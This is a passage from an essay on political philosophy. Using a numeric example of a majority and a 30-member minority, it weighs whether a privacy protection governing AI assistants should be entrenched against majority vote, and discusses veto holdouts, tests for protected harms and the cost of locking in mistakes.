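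Personalisation fails for P because the danger comes from other people's assistants. Even if each of the other 70 people independently had a 99 per cent chance of leaving P on, the chance that at least one switched it off would be about 50 per cent. Letting communities choose also fails, because a community that adopts P protects its members only from each other. Showing users several answers that reflect different values would be no better, since one of the answers could contain the name.

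Moving T to personal settings could even hurt N, because N relies on T to divide the majority in both vote trading and quadratic voting. A group should therefore settle protections like P before it takes easy questions off the ballot.

### What vetoes cost

A veto can block a change that would help nearly everyone. Suppose N's danger has partly passed, so P is now worth only 5 units to each member. If P were removed, N would lose 150 units and the others would gain 280. But if each member has a separate veto and demands 10 units to give it up, the demands total 300, which is more than the others would gain, so P stays. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, raise a similar objection to dividing resources among too many owners. Giving N one collective veto would make a deal easier, but 20 members could then trade away the protection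 of the other 10. A liability rule also prevents holdouts, but it lets an outsider set the compensation.

The group must also decide who gets a veto. One hundred people can form more than 10³⁰ groups, and many of them want incompatible things. If every bloc of at least 30 could entrench one clause, M1 could entrench T while M2 entrenched the rejection of T.

One possible test is whether each member of the protected group would lose at least 9 units without the clause and no outsider would lose more than 5 with it. P and S pass, while T fails because its opponents would lose 12. This test is close to Dahl's condition for letting an intense minority prevail, but it requires comparing losses between people, which entrenchment seemed to avoid. A list of protected harms, such as violence or exposure to it, would be easier to apply, though someone would still have to write it. It would cover P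 but probably not S.

Entrenchment can also preserve a mistake. Goldstein and Salib argue that democracy corrects errors because every policy is provisional. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and remove the people responsible. The ability to correct errors matters more if technology makes it easier to lock in a policy for a very long time. Suppose P turned out to obstruct searches for missing people, and each opponent's loss rose from 4 to 8. The losses would then total 560 and the gains 300, but N could still refuse to give P up.

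This is a serious objection to making P permanent, but it doesn't show that an ordinary majority should control P. Goldstein and Salib themselves count on rights to stop majorities from swamping minorities. They also say that losers accept elections because they expect to win later, but N has little reason to expect that when it loses every vote 70 to 30.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily the group can reverse them. If the values of P cover ten years, the group loses 130 units overall by wrongly keeping it for five years. If the group instead removes P and restores it after a year, N may already have lost all 300 units, while the others have gained only 28. Regular reviews could limit the damage from a bad protection, but if the same 70 people decided them, N would face the original vote again each time.
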